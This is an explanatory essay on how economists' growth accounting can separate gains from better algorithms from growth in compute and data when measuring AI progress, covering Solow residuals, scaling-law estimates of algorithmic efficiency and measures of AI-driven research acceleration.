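# Separating algorithmic efficiency from input growth when measuring self-improving AI

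## The question and the two stages of AI progress

AI systems improve partly because developers use more inputs, mainly chips, data and people, and partly because they find better methods for using those inputs. Economists separate similar effects in whole economies through growth accounting. They subtract the growth of labour and capital from the growth of output and call the remainder total factor productivity. For AI, the remainder is the improvement that comes from better methods. Measuring it has become harder and more important because AI models have begun to do part of the research that improves AI models.

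The Chinese developer DeepSeek released V3 at the end of 2024 and V4-Pro in 2026. V4-Pro is the better model, and DeepSeek lists upgrades to its architecture and optimisation, so some of the gain surely came from better methods. But V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of words), by the count of the data company Kili Technology, while V4-Pro learned from 33 trillion. DeepSeek also used more multilingual material and more scientific papers for V4-Pro, and filtered out auto-generated web pages, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. Comparing the two models' test scores can't show how much of the improvement came from the new architecture, because the methods, the amount of text and the kind of text all changed at once.

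Outsiders usually know less than this. In April 2026, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored well above the company's earlier trend. *Over eight months of progress in two* (2026) reports Anthropic's own estimates that improvement had sped up by a factor of 1.86 or 4.28, depending on where one places the bend in the trend line. But Anthropic has not published the model's training compute, and either an unusually large training run or a more efficient one would raise the score.

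### Compute, efficiency and effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that it takes to train a model. The standard approximation, which *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses, is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Two of the six operations run a token forward through the network, and the other four work out how to adjust the parameters. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates only 49 billion of them for any one token, so by this rule training on its 33 trillion tokens took about 10²⁵ operations. At V3's model size, the extra text alone would have multiplied compute by 2.2. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest training runs across the industry have used about four times more compute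 each year for a decade.

A scaling law is a fitted curve that predicts a model's performance from its training compute, size and data. One rough version uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, find that the score rises by about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, or about 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At this rate, a developer with unchanged methods would have needed roughly twelve times the compute to achieve the same gain. This estimate is only indicative, because the slope comes from comparing different models rather than from running one recipe at several sizes.

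Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If the compute needed halves, efficiency doubles. Gains in efficiency are easiest to see between models trained with similar amounts of compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as the much older GPT-3, but it scores substantially higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) converts that difference into a twofold to fivefold efficiency gain per year.

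Broader estimates vary widely. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to 231 language models and found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, nearly a threefold gain each year. That estimate covered only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Epoch AI's 2026 essay also includes the later phases, and its best guess is a tenfold gain each year, with an 80% interval of two to fifty times. "Algorithmic" gains here include those from better-chosen training text, which reduces the compute needed just as a better architecture does. Epoch AI suspects that data explains most of the gain.

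Effective compute multiplies the two quantities together:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency.

Genewein and colleagues calculate the yearly growth of effective compute from three factors: computation per dollar grows 1.5 times, spending on hardware 2.5 times, and algorithmic efficiency 3 times. The product is about 11, which they round down to 10. Since the factors multiply, their logarithms add, and algorithms' share of the total is about 45%. Using Epoch AI's best guess of 10 for algorithmic efficiency instead of 3 raises that share above 60%, and the ends of Epoch's interval give about a third and three-quarters. So even for the simplest version of the question, how much of the progress comes from better methods, the answer could plausibly be more or less than half.

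All this arithmetic treats an innovation as reducing the compute needed by the same factor at every size of training run. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) does the same in its main model, which represents an innovation as a shift of the whole line on a chart of capability against the logarithm of compute. If an innovation also changes the line's slope, no single number describes its benefit.

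### Two stages, two questions

Algorithmic efficiency appears in the formula above as something a developer simply has. Somebody had to discover it, however, and the discovering has inputs of its own. Cunningham and colleagues therefore model AI progress as two linked production processes. In words:

capability = F(training compute × algorithmic efficiency, data)

gain in algorithmic efficiency = G(human researchers, experimental compute, AI research labour, efficiency already reached)

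We call these the capability stage and the research stage. Experimental compute is the compute a laboratory uses for trial runs rather than for the final training of a model it releases. AI research labour is research that models do, and the laboratory must use compute to run them. G includes the last item because past discoveries make the next one either easier or harder.

Chips are used in both stages, which often causes confusion. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs and 90% for experiments. A laboratory could therefore double its chips without changing its training runs. Other research inputs have also grown quickly. Total staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal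 coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

"How much of the improvement came from algorithms?" is about the capability stage. One can answer it by comparing models' compute and scores, without knowing how many people worked on them. Answering "Are researchers getting more productive, and is AI the cause?", which is about the research stage, requires measuring the effort that went into finding the better algorithms.

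The two answers can conflict. For a rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year and that research effort, an index combining people, experiments and AI labour, also triples. Under these assumptions, algorithms contribute a large share of the growth in effective compute. But researchers are not becoming more productive in the sense that matters for acceleration, because each year they need three times as much effort as the year before to achieve the same proportional improvement.

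Measured efficiency can also rise with hardly any new discoveries. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) traces 88% of the efficiency gains it extrapolates to two innovations whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. If this is right, developers got much of the "algorithmic" gain by scaling up ideas they already had. The 88% figure is a long extrapolation from small experiments, but the possibility means that rising efficiency alone doesn't show that research has become more productive.

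The opposite mistake is to use a measure from the research stage to judge how much better algorithms improved a model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Code is one input to research, and the company says the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, agrees, but argues that if a line of code is still worth as much as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree. Even if he is right, his estimate is of what goes into finding better algorithms, and does not show what share of the last model's improvement came from them.

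Faster progress in capability is not enough to establish its cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A larger compute budget, more staff, or a new method that people found without AI's help could each produce such a speed-up.

Anthropic's safety policy separates the question of whether AI progress has sped up from the question of why. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration has two parts. Capabilities must be improving, or about to improve, at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research, and the cause must plausibly be AI automating that research rather than faster growth in compute or other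 inputs. A good measure of capability is enough to test the first part, but testing the second requires an account of everything else that changed. This makes the roughly doubled pace reported in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) much harder to interpret than a benchmark chart.

### Why feedback changes the stakes

If AI contributed nothing to research, forecasters would still use the split, mainly to predict what happens when the inputs stop growing. Compute cannot quadruple every year indefinitely, because power and capital will eventually limit it. Based on the figures from Genewein and colleagues, effective compute would then grow about threefold a year, from algorithms alone, instead of tenfold.

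Even the threefold gain depends on growing inputs. Suppose a laboratory raises its algorithmic efficiency from 1 to 3 in one year and then freezes its research effort. Suppose also, for illustration, that a fixed effort adds a fixed amount of efficiency each year. Efficiency then rises to 5 and 7 over the next two years, so the yearly improvement falls from a factor of 3 to 1.67 and then to 1.4.

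Now suppose the better algorithms produce better AI, and that AI does research. Research effort then grows even though the laboratory has hired no one and bought no chips. If effective research effort rises in proportion to efficiency, the laboratory adds 2 to efficiency in the first year, 6 in the second and 18 in the third, so efficiency keeps tripling each year. If effort rises more than proportionally, the growth rate increases. If it rises less than proportionally, growth still slows, but later than it would with fixed effort. The first year looks the same on a capability chart in each case, so a forecaster needs to know what drove that year's growth.

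People use "recursive self-improvement" for several situations along this path. In the mildest, AI makes human researchers faster, but people still decide what to work on. This is already happening. In a March 2026 poll of 130 staff on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, though Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Anthropic also tested its models' research judgement. At 129 moments chosen because a researcher then took a wrong turn, Mythos Preview proposed a better next step 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's move was already strong, Claude models did better only about 20% of the time.

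Full automation is a much higher bar. Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish automation from "automatability", which holds once AI can make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at equal cost. A laboratory might reach that point and still employ people for years because of regulation or because it is slow to adapt.

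Self-sustaining acceleration is defined by growth rates, regardless of who does the work. It occurs when AI systems are enough to speed up progress in capabilities with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. (An "intelligence explosion" in the strict sense, where capability goes to infinity in finite time, is a stronger claim.) Automating research does not guarantee acceleration, because if each discovery makes the next one sufficiently harder, progress will slow down even in a laboratory with no humans. The statistician I. J. Good did not separate automation from acceleration when he wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion.

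Acceleration could begin before full automation. It depends on how much each improvement in the models adds to research effort, and that addition could be large enough while people still choose the problems. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that one more ECI point would have to raise research productivity by about 15% for progress to accelerate. They estimate that each point has raised it by perhaps 9% on average since early 2025, though they think the effect has been strengthening.

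Limited compute may separate the two stages for some time. Anthropic expects that once AI systems build their successors, the pace of development will depend on the availability of compute and on how fast the systems find new efficiencies. If those efficiencies help only in larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest many past ones did, then even a fully automated laboratory would have to wait for more chips to benefit from them.

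## How economists compute a productivity residual

Both stages of AI progress combine growing inputs with improving methods, which makes their effects hard to separate. Economists faced the same problem in national economies, where hours worked, machinery and technology all change together. By the late 1950s they had a standard way to separate these effects using only data on prices and quantities. The method relies on several assumptions, some of which fit an AI laboratory poorly.

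### From a production function to a residual

The calculation starts from a production function, an equation for how much output a given set of inputs can produce:

Y = A × F(K, L)

Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and L is labour, usually measured in hours. A is a multiplier that economists can't observe directly. If A rises by 1%, the same capital and labour produce 1% more output.

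Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum: log Y = log A + log F(K, L). Differentiating that sum with respect to time gives growth rates:

growth of Y = growth of A + (elasticity of capital × growth of K) + (elasticity of labour × growth of L)

An elasticity is the percentage change in output caused by a 1% change in one input, with the others held fixed. National statistics include the growth of output, capital and labour, but not the elasticities, because nobody can give an economy 1% more machines, keep everything else the same and measure the change in output.

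Economists therefore infer the elasticities from prices. In a competitive market, a firm keeps adding machines until the last one earns just what it costs to rent. At that point the rental price r equals the output price p times the machine's marginal product, meaning the extra output from one more machine. The elasticity of capital is its marginal product multiplied by K/Y. Substituting r/p for the marginal product gives rK/pY, which is capital's share of total income. The same argument with wages gives labour's share. So

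residual = growth of Y − (capital's share × growth of K) − (labour's share × growth of L)

and if the assumptions hold, the residual equals the growth of A.

*Total Factor Productivity* (Hulten, 2001), a history of the method, gives official figures for American private business from 1948 to 1996. Output grew 3.4% a year, capital 3.7% and labour 1.4%. Suppose capital's share of income was 35%, which roughly reproduces the official result. Capital then accounts for 0.35 × 3.7 = 1.3 percentage points of annual growth and labour for 0.65 × 1.4 = 0.9. Subtracting both from 3.4 leaves a residual of 1.2 points a year.

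A productivity residual does not identify why growth changes. In the same figures, output growth fell from 4.0% to 2.7% a year after 1973 and the residual fell from 2.1% to 0.3%, while capital grew almost as fast as before. Economists could see that the slowdown was in the residual, but they disagreed about its cause. Some suspected that statisticians were mismeasuring services, and others that firms were slow to absorb information technology.

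### The first results

Robert Solow derived the formula from the production function in *Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function* (1957). Others had already calculated output per unit of input, but without this derivation. Solow applied the formula to the US private nonfarm economy from 1909 to 1949. Because he assumed constant returns to scale, he could divide output and capital by hours worked and calculate how much of the growth in output per hour came from growth in capital per hour. He had no data on idle machinery, so he reduced each year's capital stock by the unemployment rate.

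Linking the yearly residuals gave an index of A that rose from 1 to about 1.81, while output per hour, in constant prices, rose from about 62 cents to $1.28. Dividing $1.28 by 1.81 gives about 70 cents, which is what an hour would have produced in 1949 with the extra capital and no change in A. Capital therefore accounted for about 8 of the 65 cents of growth, and the residual accounted for the other seven-eighths. Because the two effects multiply, the split depends somewhat on the arithmetic, and in logarithms the residual's share is 83%. Solow called the residual "technical change", but he used the phrase for any shift in the production function, including one caused by better-educated workers.

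Abramovitz (1956), in *Resource and Output Trends in the United States Since 1870*, had found much the same a year earlier. Between the decades 1869–78 and 1944–53, net national product per person roughly quadrupled. Hours worked per person fell by 6%, and capital per person tripled. He gave hours three times the weight of capital, in line with their shares of income in 1929. With the 1870s as the base, total input per person rose by 44%, since (3 × 0.94 + 2.97) / 4 is about 1.45, so productivity must have risen by 175%. With the 1920s as the base, when capital was cheaper relative to labour, total input rose by only 14% and productivity by 250%. The choice of base changes the estimates considerably, but productivity grew much more than input in both cases.

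Economists knew little about why productivity rises, so Abramovitz described its importance as "some sort of measure of our ignorance" about the causes of growth, rather than as a discovery about technology. He also thought his figures understated the inputs, because employment had shifted from teenagers and old men towards people of more productive ages, and the capital figures left out spending on education, health and research. Dale Jorgenson and Zvi Griliches later tried to eliminate the residual by measuring inputs better, though Abramovitz had expected a large part of it to remain.

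Hulten separates what economists want the residual to capture, the effects of new techniques and better organisation, from what else ends up in it. The residual also picks up measurement errors, missing inputs, and errors from adding unlike things together or choosing the wrong production function. Swings in demand affect it too. In a recession, machines stand idle but remain in the capital stock, so the residual falls even though production techniques have not worsened.

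National statistics usually count researchers as labour and their equipment as capital. If a research project benefits society no more than it benefits the firm that paid for it, these inputs already account for the gain, and none of it appears in the residual. The only gains from innovation left in the residual are the costless ones, such as those from ideas that spread to other firms for free. In the AI calculation, by contrast, the capability stage does not count researchers or experimental compute as inputs, so its residual includes the discoveries that laboratories paid for. The share of AI progress due to algorithms is therefore not directly comparable with the share of national growth due to total factor productivity.

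Even an accurate residual can understate how much technology contributes to growth, because better technology makes investment more profitable, which attracts more capital. For the United States from 1948 to 1966, Hulten put the ordinary residual at 34% of output growth. When he also credited technology with the investment it had induced, the figure rose to 64%. Something similar probably happens in AI, where a better training method makes each chip more valuable and gives developers a reason to buy more.

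### What happens when the assumptions fail

Constant returns to scale means that 10% more of every input yields 10% more output. Hulten points out that the derivation above does not require this assumption. It usually enters through the way statisticians measure capital's income. Most firms own their machines, so there is no rental price to use, and statisticians assign to capital whatever income is left after wages. The labor and capital shares therefore have to add up to one.

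Suppose that in the postwar American example 1% more of both inputs raised output by 1.2%, with each elasticity a fifth above its share. Inputs would then explain 2.6 points of growth instead of 2.2, and the true growth of A would be about 0.8 points instead of 1.2. The other 0.4 points or so would come from economies of scale. Such errors can be large. In a study that Hulten cites, Ingmar Prucha and Ishaq Nadiri broke down a residual of about 2% a year in the American electrical machinery industry from 1960 to 1980. They attributed 42% of it to economies of scale, 21% to the costs of adjusting inputs and only 35% to technical innovation.

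The second assumption, that employers pay each input the value of its marginal product, fails when firms have market power. If firms charge 20% more than their marginal cost, labour's elasticity is 20% higher than its share of income. In the American example it would be 0.78 instead of 0.65, leaving 0.22 for capital under constant returns. The usual shares therefore give capital too much weight, and because capital grew faster than labour, they understate the residual, which would be 1.5 points instead of 1.2. Hulten sees no way to correct this within Solow's method, because the method infers marginal products only from prices.

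Cunningham and colleagues rely on a weaker condition when they analyse AI research. They assume only that a laboratory achieves its research effort at the lowest cost, which means it moves money between people and chips until the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount of research effort. Each input's cost share, its fraction of total spending, is then proportional to its elasticity, and equal to it under constant returns. The laboratory need not make a profit or sell in a competitive market, which is useful because research effort has no selling price. But it must know what an extra researcher or chip would contribute, and be able to buy as much of each as it wants. A laboratory that cannot get enough chips at the going price will spend less on them than their elasticity warrants, so the cost share will understate how much compute matters. Cunningham and colleagues accept that laboratories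 may misjudge marginal products, in which case the shares reflect what managers believe those products to be.

### Neutral, augmenting and embodied change

Multiplying the whole function by A assumes that an improvement raises the productivity of all inputs equally. Economists call this Hicks-neutral change, after John Hicks. A better way of scheduling work might be an example if it raises output by 5% both in a workshop full of machines and in one that relies on hand tools.

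Many improvements help one input more than another. Input-augmenting change puts a separate multiplier on each:

Y = F(a × K, b × L)

If new software lets each machine do the work of two, the effectiveness of capital, a, doubles, while the effectiveness of labour, b, does not change. The residual then equals capital's share times the growth of a, plus labour's share times the growth of b. It still measures productivity growth correctly, but it no longer tracks the pace of invention. If innovation makes machines 4% more effective every year and does nothing for labour, the residual is 1.4 points when capital's share is 35% and 1.8 points when it is 45%, even though the pace of invention is the same. Unequal augmentation can also make the total change in productivity between two dates depend on the path the economy took between them, which is a problem for the index numbers statisticians use.

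Under effective compute, AI progress is input-augmenting because better algorithms multiply compute but not data. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) accordingly classifies algorithmic efficiency as capital-augmenting technical progress. On this view, the value of a better algorithm depends on how scarce compute is. If a developer has plenty of chips but has run out of good text, doubling compute efficiency will improve the model very little, while a method that learns more from each page could help a lot.

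Embodied change is improvement built into new equipment, so a firm that keeps its old machines gets none of the benefit, and the speed of progress depends on how quickly firms invest. A statistician can count a new machine as more capital than an old one, which moves the improvement out of the residual and into the inputs. Estimates of its share of the residual vary. Hulten calculated that embodied change accounted for about 20% of the residual in American manufacturing from 1949 to 1983. Jeremy Greenwood, Zvi Hercowitz and Per Krusell, who adjusted investment for prices differently, calculated that it accounted for 58% of the national residual from 1954 to 1990.

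Technical change in AI is embodied in both models and hardware. Developers must train a new model to benefit from a new architecture. Some methods also depend on the hardware. For example, training with eight-bit numbers is faster on chips designed for that format. An analyst who counts operations will record this gain as extra compute, while one who counts chips will record it in the residual.

Technical change can also alter the elasticities of labour and compute, which none of these descriptions covers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks and gives better AI technology two effects. It raises the output of a unit of compute on the tasks AI can already do, which is ordinary augmentation, and it raises the share of tasks AI can do at all. The second effect changes the elasticities because it lets compute replace people in work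 that only people could do before. An analyst who kept using last year's weights would misattribute part of the change.

### The counterparts in AI

Output is the hardest element to match. National statisticians can use prices to add up cars and haircuts, but even they have difficulty accounting for better products. Hulten gives the example of two economies with identical inputs, where one learns to make twice as many goods and the other learns to make goods that people value twice as much. Productivity in physical units doubles in the first and stays flat in the second, although their inhabitants are equally well off. Progress in AI models is almost entirely an improvement in quality, as in the second economy.

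One could infer the value of capability from what customers pay. Developers post prices for tokens but not for capability, so the price of capability has to be estimated with a statistical model. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, relates token prices to a capability scale built from benchmark scores. He estimates that prices at constant capability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. He then removed six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data. The ranking of models hardly changed, but under two of his three ways of handling measurement error, the estimated yearly fall in log price shrank by 0.40 or more. Growth accounting has the same weakness, because it depends on how far apart two models are as well as which is better.

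Minutes of work are a more natural unit for measuring productivity. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work with one of 13 models or with none. Each year of model progress cut the time a task took by about 8%. Relating the savings to both training compute and release date, Merali attributes 56% of the gain to compute and the remaining 44% to algorithmic progress. This is Solow's subtraction, with compute as the input. But the result describes people and models working together. When the models worked alone, the quality of their output rose with compute, but the quality of the work people did with their help did not improve from one model generation to the next.

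Compute has a standard unit, though developers often keep secret how much they use. How to account for data is less settled. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) argues for treating it as a separate input, since developers must acquire it, often at considerable cost, and its usefulness depends on its content. An analyst who leaves data out counts the benefit of better text as part of the residual, as Epoch AI does in its efficiency estimates.

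The weights differ most from Solow's. Douglas and Verstyuk tried traditional weights, inferring a weight of 0.20 on computing capital from payrolls in American research and development organisations. At that weight, computing power that doubles every two years would by itself double research output every ten, and papers and patents in AI did grow at about that rate. But their index of benchmark performance doubled every two and a half to three years. Part of the gap may come from their assumption that AI used a constant share of the country's computing power, an assumption they doubt. Still, a weight that fits one measure of output can fit another badly.

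For the capability stage, researchers usually take the weight from a scaling law or a regression instead. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes a simple regression of each model's capability on its release date and the logarithm of its training compute. The slope on compute replaces the cost share as the weight. This method doesn't require assuming competitive markets, but the slope is only as reliable as the comparison used to estimate it, and compute and algorithms have tended to improve at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate.

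Unlike Solow, AI researchers then divide the residual by the slope to express it in units of compute. The result is sensitive to the slope. With Cunningham and colleagues' slope of 6.5 ECI points, better methods that add 13 points at unchanged compute count as about a sevenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency. With a slope of 5 points, the same improvement would count as more than a thirteenfold gain.

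In the research stage, cost shares can serve as weights if laboratories disclose them. The table covers the capability stage.

| Element | In a national economy | In AI's capability stage | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Goods and services at constant prices | A benchmark score or an index such as the ECI | Poor: capability has no natural unit and no market price, so its growth rate depends on the scale |
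| Inputs | Hours worked and capital | Training compute and data | Fair for compute when developers publish it; poor for data, which analysts often leave in the residual |
| Weights | Shares of income or cost | The slope of capability against compute, usually from scaling laws | Poor: the slope depends on the capability scale and on which models one compares |
| Residual | Growth of A, as a percentage of output | Growth of algorithmic efficiency, as a multiple of training compute | Partial: the subtraction is the same, but the AI version adds a division by the slope and includes research that laboratories paid for |

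## How the algorithmic residual is estimated for AI

AI researchers have no income shares to use as weights, so they estimate the effect of better algorithms in one of two ways. They either hold performance fixed and track how much compute developers need to reach it, or fit a scaling law to many models and attribute whatever model size and data do not explain to a time trend. For language models, both methods usually give severalfold gains per year, but estimates range from less than twofold to several hundredfold. Most of the spread comes from differences in what researchers count and from uncertainty about one slope.

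### Holding performance fixed

In a 2020 study of image classification, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI held performance fixed at the accuracy that AlexNet, the leading neural network of 2012, achieved on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They re-implemented popular open-source models and measured the compute each needed to match AlexNet. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reports that this requirement fell 44-fold over roughly seven years, halving about every 15 months. Hernandez and Brown also found that a 2017 transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute, which is almost a fourfold gain each year.

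This method compares training runs that reach the same performance level, so it doesn't require a theory of how compute produces performance. But the estimate applies only to that level. Few developers in 2020 wanted a model that performed only as well as AlexNet, and a technique that saves compute at that level may save a different proportion at the frontier.

The best-documented recent example is a public competition called the NanoGPT speedrun. Entrants train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its loss, or prediction error on text it has not seen, falls to a fixed target. The target is the loss of a reproduction of the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. METR (2026) counts 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

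METR cites an estimate by Parker Whitfill of MIT that the time needed to reach GPT-2's loss on the same hardware has fallen 707-fold since 2019, or by a factor of about 2.6 a year. Some of that speed-up comes from performing operations faster, for example with lower-precision arithmetic, rather than from needing fewer of them. Algorithmic efficiency counts only the number of operations, and by that measure the gain is a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year, which compounds to between 27-fold and 41-fold over seven years. On a log scale, that is a little over half of the total speed-up.

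Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, uses the same speedrun competition to estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 1.61 a year. The competition holds the training text constant. Adding a rough allowance for better text and better use of it raises the estimate to about 2.2.

Cost figures also reflect cheaper chips. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), puts the cost of training a model of GPT-2's standard at about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in 2026, a 600-fold fall. Gundlach estimates that computation became about ten times cheaper between 2019 and 2024, which leaves a roughly sixtyfold fall due to everything else. Karpathy's target was the largest GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests, so his figure and Whitfill's don't describe quite the same achievement either.

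An efficiency gain also doesn't measure how much anyone invented. METR sorted the speedrun records by where the idea came from. Techniques that entrants took directly from papers and software libraries account for a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work for 3.0, and ideas that began in the competition for only 1.6.

Retraining frontier models for a comparison like this would cost too much, so researchers usually look for suitable pairs among released models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* takes a narrow band of capability, finds the first model in it, and fits a line through the later models that set new lows for training compute. Across ten bands, the yearly reduction in training compute ranges from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a similar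 method on models from 2023 to 2025 and estimates a 16- to 60-fold reduction per year.

With so few models on each line, the results can be absurd. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI points out that a fivefold gain every month would compound to a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, in a year.

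Later developers can also train on the first model's outputs, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, for example, kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's BERT while using about 3% of its training compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed to catch up, but it doesn't help a developer go beyond the best existing model, and the usual calculation leaves out the compute used to train the original. A catch-up rate is therefore probably too high for forecasting progress at the frontier.

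### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers can also value a single innovation by working out how much extra compute the old method would need to match it. Tom Davidson and colleagues introduced this measure, the compute-equivalent gain, in a 2023 paper on techniques that improve a model after its main training. One example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Such techniques add little training compute, so Davidson and colleagues expressed their value as the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement.

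Suppose a technique raises a model's test score from 40 to 50, and models built the same way gain 10 points whenever their training compute rises fivefold. The technique's compute-equivalent gain is then five. According to Epoch AI's summary, Davidson and colleagues usually found gains of 5 to 30 for individual techniques.

If an innovation saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, its compute-equivalent gain equals the rise in algorithmic efficiency. Gains from independent innovations multiply. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who describes frequent gains of about 1.2x, occasional gains of 2x and rare gains of 10x. Four independent gains of 1.2x would slightly more than double efficiency.

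### Fitting a scaling law with a time trend

In a 2022 study of computer vision, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted one equation to models of many sizes and dates, so they didn't need to search for matching pairs. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every nine months. They then applied the method to language models with Ho and colleagues.

The starting point is a scaling law that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

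L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. The second term shrinks as N grows, and the third shrinks as D grows. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from data.

Ho and colleagues let algorithms multiply both inputs. If t is the number of years since a reference date, then

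effective parameters = N × e^(g_N × t)

effective data = D × e^(g_D × t)

where g_N and g_D are the yearly growth rates of efficiency. Putting these into the scaling law gives

L = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−α × g_N × t) + (B / D^β) × e^(−β × g_D × t)

Both error terms now shrink over time even if N and D stay the same, and the speed at which they shrink is the estimate of algorithmic progress.

Since training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, algorithms raise effective compute at the rate g_N + g_D, so the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every ln 2 / (g_N + g_D) years. For example, if parameter efficiency doubled every 24 months and data efficiency every 12 months, the compute needed would halve every 8 months. In the actual fit, nearly all the gain came from data efficiency. Epoch AI has since warned that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most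 of the gain to parameter efficiency, although the combined rate was more stable.

The data are over 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 on three collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one called the Penn Treebank. Ho and colleagues gathered more than 400 models, of which 231 had a known loss, date, parameter count and amount of training text. They compared about 90 versions of the equation by leaving out each model in turn and predicting its result from the rest. Their preferred version gives each collection its own A and B, and sets E to zero because the data were too noisy to estimate it.

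The headline estimate has stayed at about eight months, but its uncertainty has grown. The March 2024 preprint gave 8.4 months for the preferred equation, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14. The later conference version gives about 8 months in its abstract, with a 90% interval of about 2 to 22. The newer interval is wider despite its lower confidence level, partly because it pools all the main versions of the equation. The preferred version alone now gives 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3. Epoch AI also attributes the widening to updated data, and says Whitfill found a bug in the code that made little difference to the numbers.

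The interval widened from 1.8- to 5.3-fold a year to 1.5- to 64-fold a year. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the fast end, but even without it, a forecaster who treats "threefold a year" as a known constant ignores most of the uncertainty the study found in its estimate.

The same method can estimate the value of a large innovation. Ho and colleagues added a term for models that use the transformer and estimated its compute-equivalent gain at 9.6, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5. On a logarithmic scale, that is nearly a quarter of nine years' algorithmic progress. They do not think their data can support estimates for individual smaller innovations.

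Besides better text, the time trend may reflect a gradual move towards more favourable ways of running the tests, though Ho and colleagues doubt that this explains much of the trend.

The equation also assumes that every developer in a given year has equally good algorithms. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that developers choose their compute partly according to how good their algorithms are. If those with better algorithms train larger models, the regression attributes some of the gains from algorithms to compute, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. If they train smaller models, the estimate is too high. Epoch AI takes the objection seriously and says the true rate could be up to nine times slower than the published one.

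### Dividing the credit

The fitted trend implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2014 and 2023, while the compute developers used grew about a millionfold. On a logarithmic scale, compute supplied 58% of the growth in effective compute and algorithms 42%. But no model in the dataset shows an efficiency gain close to 22,000-fold. The experiments and literature survey in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* account for a gain of less than a hundredfold at small scales.

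The share of effective compute growth that comes from algorithms is also not their share of the improvement in performance. In the fitted equation, how much a better algorithm lowers the loss depends on the size of the model and its training text. The share of the improvement credited to algorithms therefore depends on whether their effect is calculated before or after that of the extra compute.

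Erdil and Besiroglu, and later Ho and colleagues, dealt with this by using Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a team's winnings among its members. Each member's share is the average amount they add when they join the team, taken over every possible order of joining.

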